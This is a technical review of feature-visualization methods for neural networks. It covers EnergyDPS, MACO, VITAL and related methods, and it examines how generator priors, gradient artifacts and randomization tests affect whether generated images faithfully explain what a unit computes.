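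### Biases of three existing approaches

Zhou and colleagues compare the sampling formula with regularized search, dataset search and prompt search. Regularized search returns a single extreme image that also reflects the penalty.

Dataset search keeps photographs whose activation exceeds a threshold. High activations are rare, so most of the selected photographs tend to be only just above the threshold, and a slightly different threshold can change the selection. Zhou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between selections made with two different thresholds is infinite. However, KL divergence is infinite whenever one distribution includes anything that the other excludes, however rare, so this result does not show that the selections differ much. In a two-dimensional simulation, they instead used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions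 give to the same event. Raising the target activation by 0.08 changed the thresholded distribution by 0.017 to 0.035 and *q* by 0.013 to 0.019. The difference is in the predicted direction, but all the changes are small.

Keeping a fixed number of top photographs has a different drawback, because a few extreme examples can hide part of what the unit responds to. One feature studied by Zhou and colleagues seemed to detect tennis balls at high activations. At lower activations, the generated pictures showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a clear ball. The two-feature model can't reproduce this shift because its ratio of B to A is fixed.

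DiffExplainer and DEXTER search over prompts, so they can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces. If *q* is not one of these, the result must be further from natural images than *q* is. Zhou and colleagues prove that the extra distance is at least the smallest KL divergence from *q* among the prompt-produced distributions that reach the required activation. They expect this limitation to matter most for internal features, many of which have no good description in words.

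Their main example is a wing-like SAE feature in DINOv3, a vision model that produces general-purpose representations of images. An SAE feature is a direction in the model's activations found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active components. DEXTER's best picture for this feature reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. But DiffExplainer, which also searches for a prompt, reached 16.5. Its prompts don't have to be real words, so DEXTER's failure may have more to do with its restricted vocabulary than with prompts in general.

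### Different pictures at the same activation

DiffExplainer and DEXTER were designed mainly to explain class scores. Zhou and colleagues argue that adding an outside goal of this kind changes what is being explained when the subject is an internal feature. To test this, they added a second term to the sampling formula:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*s*(*x*) + η*f*(*x*))

The new term *f* is a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and η is its weight. The text described a great white shark swimming underwater. Across four generated pictures, the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the activation of the SAE feature stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. With a reference image in place of the text, the pictures came to resemble that image, again at roughly the same activation.

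Zhou and colleagues accept outside goals when the purpose is to explain a classification, and object only to using them for internal features. Their experiment supports a broader conclusion. The formula can also be written as

*q*(*x*) ∝ [*p*(*x*) · exp(η*f*(*x*))] · exp(β*s*(*x*))

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the unit, so mathematically the text score is just a change of prior. A different prior can therefore replace much of what a picture shows while the activation stays almost the same. This also applies to the natural-image prior in Zhou and colleagues' method.

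### EnergyDPS

That method, EnergyDPS, draws approximate samples from *q* and uses no text. It takes an existing diffusion model as the prior and starts from random noise. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished picture from the current noisy one.
2. The target model processes this prediction and outputs the activation of the chosen feature.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy picture.
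4. The diffusion model removes some of the noise as usual, and the method adds a small change in the direction of the gradient.

Exact sampling would require a correction at every noise level, and that correction is normally impossible to calculate. Zhou and colleagues instead use the feature's activation on the predicted picture, which avoids training anything new for each feature. Some of their practical choices also affect the pictures. The score combines the feature's highest activation anywhere in the image (30%) with its average positive activation (70%), partly to suppress repetitive textures. The guidance switches off whenever the score exceeds a set limit.

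The study compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and MACO, which optimizes the image without a trained generator, on 100 randomly chosen SAE features of DINOv3 with high activations. All three methods were tuned to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them, described what the pictures had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

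| Method | Average activation | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All four people rated EnergyDPS highest, but they disagreed about the size of its lead. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The individual ratings in the paper's appendix average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. These averages differ slightly from the figures in the main table, where the two older methods are in the opposite order.

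These ratings measure interpretability, not faithfulness. The raters judged whether four pictures had something clear in common, and four clear pictures of mowers on grass would be rated highly even if the feature ignored grass. Matching the activations guarantees that the pictures excite the feature about equally, but the shark experiment shows how much the content can vary at the same activation level.

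The target model clearly influences the pictures. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues compared guided samples with unguided ones using KID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32. Guided samples differed from unguided ones by 29.7 when guidance brought the average activation to about 6, and by 64.7 when it brought the average to about 16. But this comparison doesn't separate changes that the feature responds to from changes that accompany them.

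Another of their tests shows a weakness of automatic quality scores. When they replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces, the score on QualiCLIP, a measure of image quality, fell from 0.579 to 0.479. That was still higher than MACO (0.423) or DiffExplainer (0.326), although there is no reason to think that most of the 100 features were related to faces. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations and that readers should interpret every explanation relative to its prior.

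Grass would still appear in the images even with a broad prior and perfect sampling. In the two-feature example, the distribution centred on (2, 1.6) has a KL divergence of 2 from the prior. Moving its centre to (2, 0) leaves the average activation unchanged but raises the divergence to about 5.6, because A without B is unusual among the prior's images. The rule of staying as close as possible to natural images therefore selects the version with B. Zhou and colleagues count a distribution as faithful if it reaches the required activation, so both versions are equally faithful by their standard, although only the version without B represents what the unit computes.

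The same rule can also hide things that the unit does respond to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural. If *p*(*x*) is very small, *q*(*x*) stays small unless the activation is high enough to compensate. A feature that responded mainly to the kind of invisible pattern Ilyas and colleagues studied could therefore still get a clear, recognizable picture of whatever natural scene happened to excite it.

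## Artifacts that arise without a trained generator

Searching for an image without a generator keeps the generator's associations out of the explanation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did this for a network that predicts human brain activity from video. They looked for still images that would raise the predicted activity of one brain region at a time, including a region that responds mainly to faces. A generator trained on photographs might have produced a face for that region simply because it produces faces easily. Their five searches for the region all produced facial features without a generator, which is better evidence that the network had learned what the region responds to.

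The method still shaped the pictures. With the same target model, settling the coarse structure at low resolution before adding fine detail raised the image's selectivity for the face region from 3.59 to 13.33. Allowing the search to use colour as well added a fine pink and teal texture over the face. Selection also affected which pictures were shown, since in the figure that compares the regions, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had produced.

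### Grid patterns in the gradient

Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up the fine detail. A direct search over pixels fills the image with high-frequency patterns, and according to *Feature Visualization*, careful tuning of the step size doesn't prevent this.

Part of the cause is that a convolutional layer can cover some pixels more often than others. The layer slides a small filter across the image, and its stride is the number of pixels the filter moves each time. On a single row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 lies under two filter positions and pixel 4 under only one. Backpropagation adds up the gradients from every position that covers a pixel. If all the contributions are equal, pixel 3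 receives twice the gradient of pixel 4. In two dimensions the factors multiply, and some pixels receive four times as much as others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) identified this uneven overlap as a source of the grids in images from generators that enlarge images with the same operation as this backward pass. The grids appear even when the generator's weights are still random.

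Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small group, adds a less regular pattern. Backpropagation through max pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the high frequencies in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture, rather than training, produces much of the pattern.

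### Do the patterns belong to the target model?

The gradient is an exact derivative, so if one pixel has four times the gradient of its neighbour, a very small change to it affects the activation four times as much as the same change to the neighbour. A grid that raises the activation therefore reflects a fact about the target model, though perhaps only where its filters fall.

Muzellec and colleagues tested how much the high frequencies matter near real photographs. The gradient at a photograph *x* predicts the output after a small change ε:

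*f*(*x* + ε) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ε · ∇*f*(*x*)

Removing the high frequencies from the gradient barely changed the error of this prediction. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made the error larger. The researchers concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise. This conclusion is reasonable for the small changes they tried, but activation maximization follows the gradient for hundreds of steps and can build up patterns that no single small change would contain. A filter that removes all fine patterns may also remove the useful ones that Ilyas and colleagues found.

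An image can also contain a pattern that isn't needed for a high predicted activation. Bladon and Bent's colour image gave the face region a predicted activation of 0.343, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Their greyscale image lacked the colour image's fine texture but still reached 0.339.

### Hand-made remedies

The most direct remedies are the early ones, a slight blur and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual form of the penalty is called total variation:

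*R*(*x*) = Σ ( |*x*(*i*+1, *j*) − *x*(*i*, *j*)| + |*x*(*i*, *j*+1) − *x*(*i*, *j*)| )

An edge is also a difference between neighbouring pixels, so both remedies weaken real edges along with the noise. Since a penalty acts as a prior, the smoothness of the resulting picture is not evidence about the unit. The penalty can also remove a unit's distinctive features, as in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, where every strength of the penalty smoothed away one channel's characteristic feather-like texture. Total variation is still used, and *SALVE* (2025) combines it with random transformations and a penalty on large pixel values to visualize SAE features.

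Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. The grid in the gradient depends on the positions of the filters, so it falls on a different part of the picture each time and partly cancels out. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, followed by a second shift of up to 8 pixels. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a related result, that in gradient-based explanations taking the gradient amplifies high-frequency features and random perturbation dampens them. Random transformations also bias the search towards patterns that work at many positions and angles, so if a unit needs an exact arrangement of pixels, the picture may not show it.

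A third approach changes the numbers that the search adjusts. Olah and colleagues searched over the waves that make up the image:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*w* · *z*)

Here *F*⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. The search adjusts the numbers in *z*, and *w* is a fixed weight for each frequency, larger for low frequencies. By the chain rule, the gradient for a number in *z* is *w* times the gradient for its wave. Changing that number by some amount changes the wave by *w* times that amount, so one step of plain gradient ascent moves each wave in proportion to *w*². If *w* is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly.

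The search can still reach every image, so the best possible image stays the same and only the path the search takes changes. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method merely speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which uses a similar search, also allows that it may lead to different images. In either case, the image depends on when the search stops. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* slows high frequencies in a similar way, and its images were clear after 100 steps but had visible high-frequency artifacts after 1,000 to 2,000.

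The objective can also add content. To show the range of things a unit responds to, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once, using an objective that rewarded differences between them. From a single image, one unit appeared to respond to the top of a dog's head. The varied set suggested that it responds to fur, and photographs confirmed this. But Olah and colleagues warn that rewarding differences can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes.

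### MACO

These remedies worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the Fourier search to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. Their method, MACO, prevents this excess.

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO takes the magnitudes from photographs and searches only for the phases:

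1. It averages the magnitude of each frequency over a large collection of photographs, such as ImageNet. These averages then stay fixed.
2. It combines them with the current phases to produce an image.
3. It takes a random crop, covering 25% of the image on average, and adds slight noise.
4. The target model processes the crop, and backpropagation gives the gradient for each phase.
5. It adjusts the phases and repeats the process, 256 times in all.

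Fel and colleagues made 500 images for each of three classifiers. In the intermediate layers of a vision transformer, MACO's images were closer to photographs of the intended class than the older Fourier images were (a distance of 1,097 compared with 1,817). They also tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. MACO's images therefore contain features that many classifiers use. The result is weaker evidence about features peculiar to the target model, which other classifiers would not be expected to recognize.

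They also tested whether the images helped people predict a unit's behaviour. The 174 participants saw pairs of copies of a photograph, each copy with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought excited the unit more. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's images as with no images, and about twice as high with a version that faded out the areas the search had changed least. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage. However, every unit stood for a class, such as "llama" or "broccoli", so a picture that only revealed the name of the class might have helped just as much.

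The random crops and noise that make the images look more natural also make the unit respond less strongly. For one vision transformer, removing them raised the average activation from 5.05 to 11.7 but made the images less plausible.

No generative model draws MACO's images, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes them as "model-free", but the fixed magnitudes are still a prior taken from photographs. The images for a unit that detects fine fur and a unit that detects clear sky must have the same overall amount of fine detail. The phases can gather the detail in one place but can't change the amount, so the amount is not evidence about either unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, for instance one that exposes a spurious feature, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

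Natural magnitudes also don't guarantee a natural image, because most combinations of phases with these magnitudes look like cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) nevertheless describes its MACO images as staying within the natural image distribution.

### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, borrow much more from photographs. Their method doesn't maximize the activation at all. It looks for an image that produces the same mixture of internal activations as a set of real images:

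1. It chooses 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that excite the unit most.
2. It runs them through the target model and sorts the activations within each channel of several layers by size. Averaging the sorted lists gives a target list for each channel.
3. It runs the generated image through the model and compares its largest activation with the largest in the target list, its second largest with the second largest, and so on.
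4. It changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences, and repeats.

Suppose a channel outputs 0, 5, 1 and 0 at four places in the generated image, and the target list is 3, 2, 0 and 0. The method sorts the outputs into 5, 1, 0 and 0, then pushes the 5 toward 3 and the 1 toward 2. This discourages the extreme or endlessly repeated activations that activation maximization tends to produce. But sorting discards the positions, so the method controls how much of each feature appears but not where. Görgün and colleagues report that complex arrangements, such as an ambulance, often come out badly.

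The table gives the main results for a ResNet50. The first two columns show how often the target model and CLIP assigned the generated images to the intended class. FID measures the distance between these images and real ones, so lower is better. DeepInversion is an older method that raises the class score directly while matching simpler statistics of the activations.

| Images | Target model (%) | CLIP (%) | FID |
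|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.30 | 6.73 | 422.44 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 | 360.74 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 | 35.76 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 | 58.79 |
| VITAL, 20 unrelated reference images added | 99.93 | 47.30 | 113.30 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11 | – |

MACO does far worse here than in its own evaluation, where even other classifiers usually recognized its images. The two evaluations used different networks and settings. The settings matter, because raising the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels reduced the target model's accuracy on MACO's images from 29.43% to 2.10%.

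VITAL scores better on FID partly because FID compares internal features, which VITAL matches. Görgün and colleagues concede that the score is aligned with their objective. CLIP provides a fairer comparison because it is not used to make the images, but it measures whether an image is recognizable, not whether it is faithful.

In the test with unrelated reference images, CLIP's accuracy fell by 19 points, while the target model's stayed at almost 100%. The reference images changed what the pictures showed without changing how the target model classified them, so its classifications can't confirm that the content came from the model. Görgün and colleagues interpret the test as a sign of stability, because VITAL still did better than earlier methods.

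For hidden units, VITAL tries to exclude content that merely accompanies what the unit detects. It multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. If a unit detects beaks, the grass around the birds should have low relevance and drop out. This is meant to solve the lawn-mower problem, but it depends on how accurate the relevance scores are. The main results for classes don't use these scores. When Görgün and colleagues added them for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture was reduced to the cap and the colour of the spores. If the scores are right, the stem in the picture made without them came from the reference photographs and not from anything the classifier relied on.

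On 90 hidden units, they compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most strongly. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from these 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier search and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images thus activated the units about as strongly as the top photographs did, while images from the other two methods, which are designed to maximize activation, usually activated them less.

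In a rating task, 58 participants also preferred VITAL when judging how well pictures of hidden units matched photographs that strongly excited the same units. This task favoured VITAL because the method builds its pictures to match the features of such photographs. In a separate study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would excite a hidden unit more. They were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL and 88.89% with MACO. Görgün and colleagues report no control group that made the predictions without explanatory pictures, but such a group scored 83% in a pilot for the MACO study.

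For a hidden unit, VITAL is much like a dataset search that merges its results into one picture. If all the photographs that activate a unit show a bird on a branch, only the relevance scores can separate the bird from the branch. The method also can't reveal that a unit responds to something missing from the reference images.

### SAE features inside a diffusion model

The target model may itself be an image generator. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualizes features inside a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on images in many artistic styles. It finds the stages of denoising at which a feature is most often active, then searches over the latent, the compressed description of an image that the model works on. A decoder turns the result into a picture. A penalty keeps the numbers in the latent between about −3 and 3, because the decoder turns larger values into oversaturated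 colours.

The search starts from an image drawn with the same feature amplified. Without this start, it ended in noise for all 12 channels and SAE features in one comparison. For one SAE feature, though, the starting image doesn't seem to explain the final picture. The starting images were mostly uniform grey-beige strokes, but the search produced colourful diagonal strokes from every seed, with activations of 7 to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. The photographs and paintings that activated the feature had little in common except a diagonal composition. Another feature otherwise produced human figures, but at one stage of denoising its pictures were plain, like the starting images, and its activation was only 1.8.

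While testing starting images, the researchers saw a house-like shape for one channel, then found the same shape for unrelated channels with the same random seed. The shape was an artifact, but someone who looked at only the first channel could easily have concluded that that channel detected houses.

The penalties can also change the apparent meaning of a feature. With weak settings, one SAE feature produced a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. Stronger random transformations turned it into cables, which also appeared in images that activated the feature. The researchers suggest that the stronger settings helped the search escape a poor solution. That is plausible, but they chose all the settings by eye for the best-looking pictures, and tuned them on only the first 30 channels and 30 SAE features of a single layer.

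The study also ran a sanity check on early layers, using a simple version of the method without a sparse autoencoder. The pictures were clear and showed geometric patterns and colours, like those earlier researchers found in the early layers of image classifiers. The study attributes this clarity to the gradient passing through few convolutional layers. But early layers also detect simpler things, which could explain the clarity too, and the check doesn't separate the two explanations. It supports the basic search, but not the pictures from deeper layers, which depended on a starting image and several penalties.

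## Controls that change the network, the generator or the image

A control changes one part of the process that makes an explanation and keeps the rest fixed, so any difference in the resulting image must come from that part. Researchers have varied the target model, its weights and the generator in this way. They can also edit the finished image and measure the activation again.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

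The 2016 generator draws whole objects with natural colours and sharp textures. To find out whether these qualities came from the generator alone, Nguyen and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the target model. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. In each network, 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other 1,000 contained photographs altered in one way:

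- For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back together in random order.
- For another, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green.
- For the last, they blurred the photographs.

They then searched for preferred images for both groups of output units in each network. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network. The paper's supplementary materials conclude that the prior is "not so strong that it always generates beautiful images".

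Within each network, both groups of units shared the same lower layers, and the same generator and search produced their pictures, so the difference between the pictures must have come from what the output units had learned. The test was demanding for the generator because it had been trained only on ordinary photographs and had to produce pictures quite unlike them.

The experiment shows that the prior doesn't fully determine the generated images, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary picture comes from the generator. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not measure how often, or how completely, the alterations appeared. Each network was also trained on an unusual task. It had to tell ordinary photographs from altered ones, so normal structure was evidence for one group of classes and against the other. An ordinary classifier doesn't have to make this distinction, and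 its units may ignore structure that the generator supplies anyway.

The two-feature example illustrates the problem if A is the parts of an object and B is their normal arrangement, with the same correlation of 0.8 and β = 2. A unit with weights (1, 1), which responds more when the arrangement is normal, gives the picture (3.6, 3.6). A unit with weights (1, −1), which responds less when the arrangement is normal, gives (0.4, −0.4). B changes with the unit's preference, as in the experiment. But a unit with weights (1, 0) gives (2, 1.6), even though it does not respond to B.

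A more direct test would need units that ignore a feature because of their training. For example, researchers could train a classifier on photographs in which lawn mowers stand on grass no more often than other objects do. If the generator still produced grass under the mower, the grass would probably be an artifact.

### Typical and untypical views

Some of the 2016 pictures looked odd in ways that a reader could easily have blamed on the generator. Pictures for dog units often showed patches of fur instead of a dog with four legs, and one picture showed a school bus off to the side.

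Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with such pictures and moved all the typical views in each into a new class. They added modified copies of photographs (data augmentation) to bring every class to about 1,300 images, then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. For the units for typical views, the generator produced typical pictures, such as an entire school bus with wheels and windows or an Irish terrier standing. For the units for the remaining photographs, it produced pictures like the earlier odd ones. The generator could therefore draw a whole school bus, so its failure to do so for the original unit had some other cause.

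Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause was the variety of the training photographs. The table gives the percentage that showed a typical view.

| Classes with untypical pictures | Typical photographs (%) | Classes with typical pictures | Typical photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2 | Joystick | 19 |
| Tabby cat | 3 | Lipstick | 29 |
| Irish terrier | 4 | Table lamp | 31 |
| Hartebeest | 6 | Beacon | 39 |
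| Cup | 18 | Brambling | 49 |

The pattern fits their explanation, although cup and joystick ended up in different groups despite having almost the same percentage. Two per cent of 1,300 is about 26 photographs, so the new school-bus class must have consisted mostly of modified copies. The picture generated for that class is better evidence of what the generator can draw than of what a unit normally learns about buses.

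### Under-trained and overfitted networks

In another comparison with the same generator, the pictures were poorer for the networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet. Both networks had overfitted, meaning they classified their training photographs correctly but did badly on new ones. During ordinary training, the pictures became clearer as accuracy rose over roughly the first 200,000 steps.

The quality of the pictures varied, so the generator alone did not determine it. But a poor picture is hard to interpret, because it could reflect badly learned features or a gradient that guides the search less well. A clear picture doesn't show that a unit classifies accurately either, because in the fully trained network even the units for the least accurately classified classes gave clear pictures. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on these classes to pairs of nearly identical classes,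 such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Randomizing the weights

Another way to change the target model is to replace its weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a test of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a classification. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't help anyone find out what the model learned in training.

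In the main version of the test, the researchers randomized the last layer, then the layer before it, and so on down to the input, which took 17 stages for the classifier Inception v3. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Shuffled labels have no real connection to the images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should change.

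The plain gradient of the class score passed these tests, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient travels back through the network, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the weights. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a neural network.

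Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain how edges can appear without training. It applies one filter, three pixels by three, at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a single pixel is

Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖ

where *k* runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel. The number *w*ₖ is the filter weight that falls on the pixel at position *k*, and *a*ₖ is 1 if the filter's result there is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area, *a*ₖ is the same at every position, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some results are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes. The edge is therefore visible in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

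The experiments also showed that judging maps by eye can be unreliable. Maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that combines the gradient with the image itself, still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization. But their positive and negative values had been scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

### Criticism of the test

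Later researchers accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but questioned what the test can show. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map could highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

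Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores extremely well on these checks. A common measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is zero for independent noise, so a method that outputs random dots seems highly sensitive to the network's weights.

They also object to drawing conclusions from partial randomization. Suppose the network computes *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower layers and *g* is the upper ones. Randomizing the upper layers changes only *g*. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't respond to it whatever *g* is, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers preserve even more of the original computation. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a 34-layer ResNet,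 its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

Content that survives partial randomization may therefore come from learned layers. If it survives complete randomization, it isn't evidence of learning, but it could still be a correct description of the trained network, like the highlighted digit.

### Randomization and generated explanations

New weights in the target model nearly always lead to a different generated image, because the search follows the model's gradient. A researcher therefore learns little from the fact that the image changed, and more from what stayed the same.

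*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the randomization test to a method that edits a photograph to exaggerate the features that activate a chosen unit. A penalty keeps the image's activations in an early layer close to those of the original photograph. With the trained weights, the edits moved a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards each of four bird classes. After the researchers randomized some layers, the edits moved it towards seemingly random targets. After they randomized more, the penalty dominated and the image stopped changing. The method passed the test, but the final image was still a natural-looking bird, and its appearance did not come from the randomized classifier. A trained generator could presumably also produce realistic pictures for a random network, so realism alone is not evidence about the target model.

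What a control can show also depends on the score. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to edit photographs to make a classifier change its answer, such as from "cheetah" to "leopard". The edits succeeded in 84% to 99% of cases for five trained classifiers, in 45% for a sixth and in 0% for an AlexNet with random weights. The score was based on the classifier's own label, so it doesn't measure whether the random network's images looked like leopards. They might have, because the gradient of a second, trained classifier also steered the edits.

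Randomizing a network's weights can improve the images reconstructed from it. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, rebuilt photographs from the activations of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier. The images were better when the network had random weights than when it was trained, especially for deep layers. They sampled several sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best rebuilt a reference photograph, so the weights were not entirely arbitrary. But purely random weights also gave a lower error than trained ones in their comparison on one image. A good reconstruction shows that information about the photograph has passed through the layers, which can happen without training.

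Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found something similar for text. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described a sample of the autoencoders' features, then used each description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the descriptions of features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

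Those descriptions may still have been accurate. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so an SAE feature may respond only to the word "candle", and a description that mentions the word would be correct. But Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

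In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for changing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Neither a readable description nor an accurate reconstruction is enough to show that a feature belongs to the target model.

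### Changing the generator

A researcher can also keep the target model and use a different generator, or none. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) did this in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* with a classifier trained first on ImageNet and then on the celebrity faces of CelebA. They made pictures for the same channels with StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, and with the Fourier search of Olah and colleagues, which needs no trained generator.

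The StyleGAN2 version looks for the code

*w*\* = arg max over *w* of [*F*(*G*(*w*)) − λ‖*w* − *ŵ*‖²]

where *F* is the channel's average activation, *G* is the generator and *ŵ* is its average code. The search starts from *ŵ*, and a larger λ keeps the face more typical.

The two methods often seemed to show the same imaginary person, with the same unusual facial features. Since their priors were so different, this is good evidence that the channels respond to those features. The person's gender was less reliable, as Szabó and colleagues report that it could stay the same across many runs with StyleGAN2 and still be an artifact. Repeating a search with new random numbers leaves the generator's biases in place, so agreement between runs can't rule out an artifact.

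This comparison also relied on visual judgement, and a missing feature is harder to interpret than a shared one. If the generator-free picture doesn't clearly show a man or a woman, the channel may not respond to gender, or the search may render it poorly.

Comparing two generators trained on the same photographs is a much weaker check. In the two-feature example, both would learn the correlation of 0.8 and draw (2, 1.6) for a unit that ignores B. Better training wouldn't help, because two perfect generators would have the same distribution and therefore the same artifacts.

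A prior with a different correlation is far more useful. If A and B had a correlation of −0.8, the picture for a unit that ignores B would change to (2, −1.6), while the picture for a unit with weights (1, 1) would be (0.4, 0.4). Changing the sign of the correlation therefore changes the sign of B only in the picture for the unit that ignores it. For the lawn mower, the generator would be trained on photographs in which mowers are mostly not on grass.

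Even handwritten priors aren't always independent of the photographs. The older method whose results for hidden units usually agreed with the 2016 generator's started each search from an average of real images, so the two methods may have shared some biases.

### Changing the prior's strength

Changing the strength of a prior can reveal content that the prior supplies by default. Suppose the prior in the two-feature example has mean μ instead of zero. Completing the square as before gives the mean of the generated images as

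μ + βΣ*w*

At β = 0, only μ is left. As β increases, the Σ*w* term grows while μ stays the same, so a feature that is present at β = 0 and doesn't grow with β comes from the prior. The method can't separate the features that activate a unit from features correlated with them, because Σ*w* contains both and β multiplies them equally.

StyleGAN2's average face is a default of this kind. With a small λ, the pictures in Szabó and colleagues' study became caricatures. The researchers also damaged one unit by reversing the signs of its largest weights, one more for each new picture. Most of the reversals changed the picture little, but eventually the search could no longer move away from the average face. That face was believable, but the unit had done nothing to shape it, and a viewer could not have known this from the picture alone.

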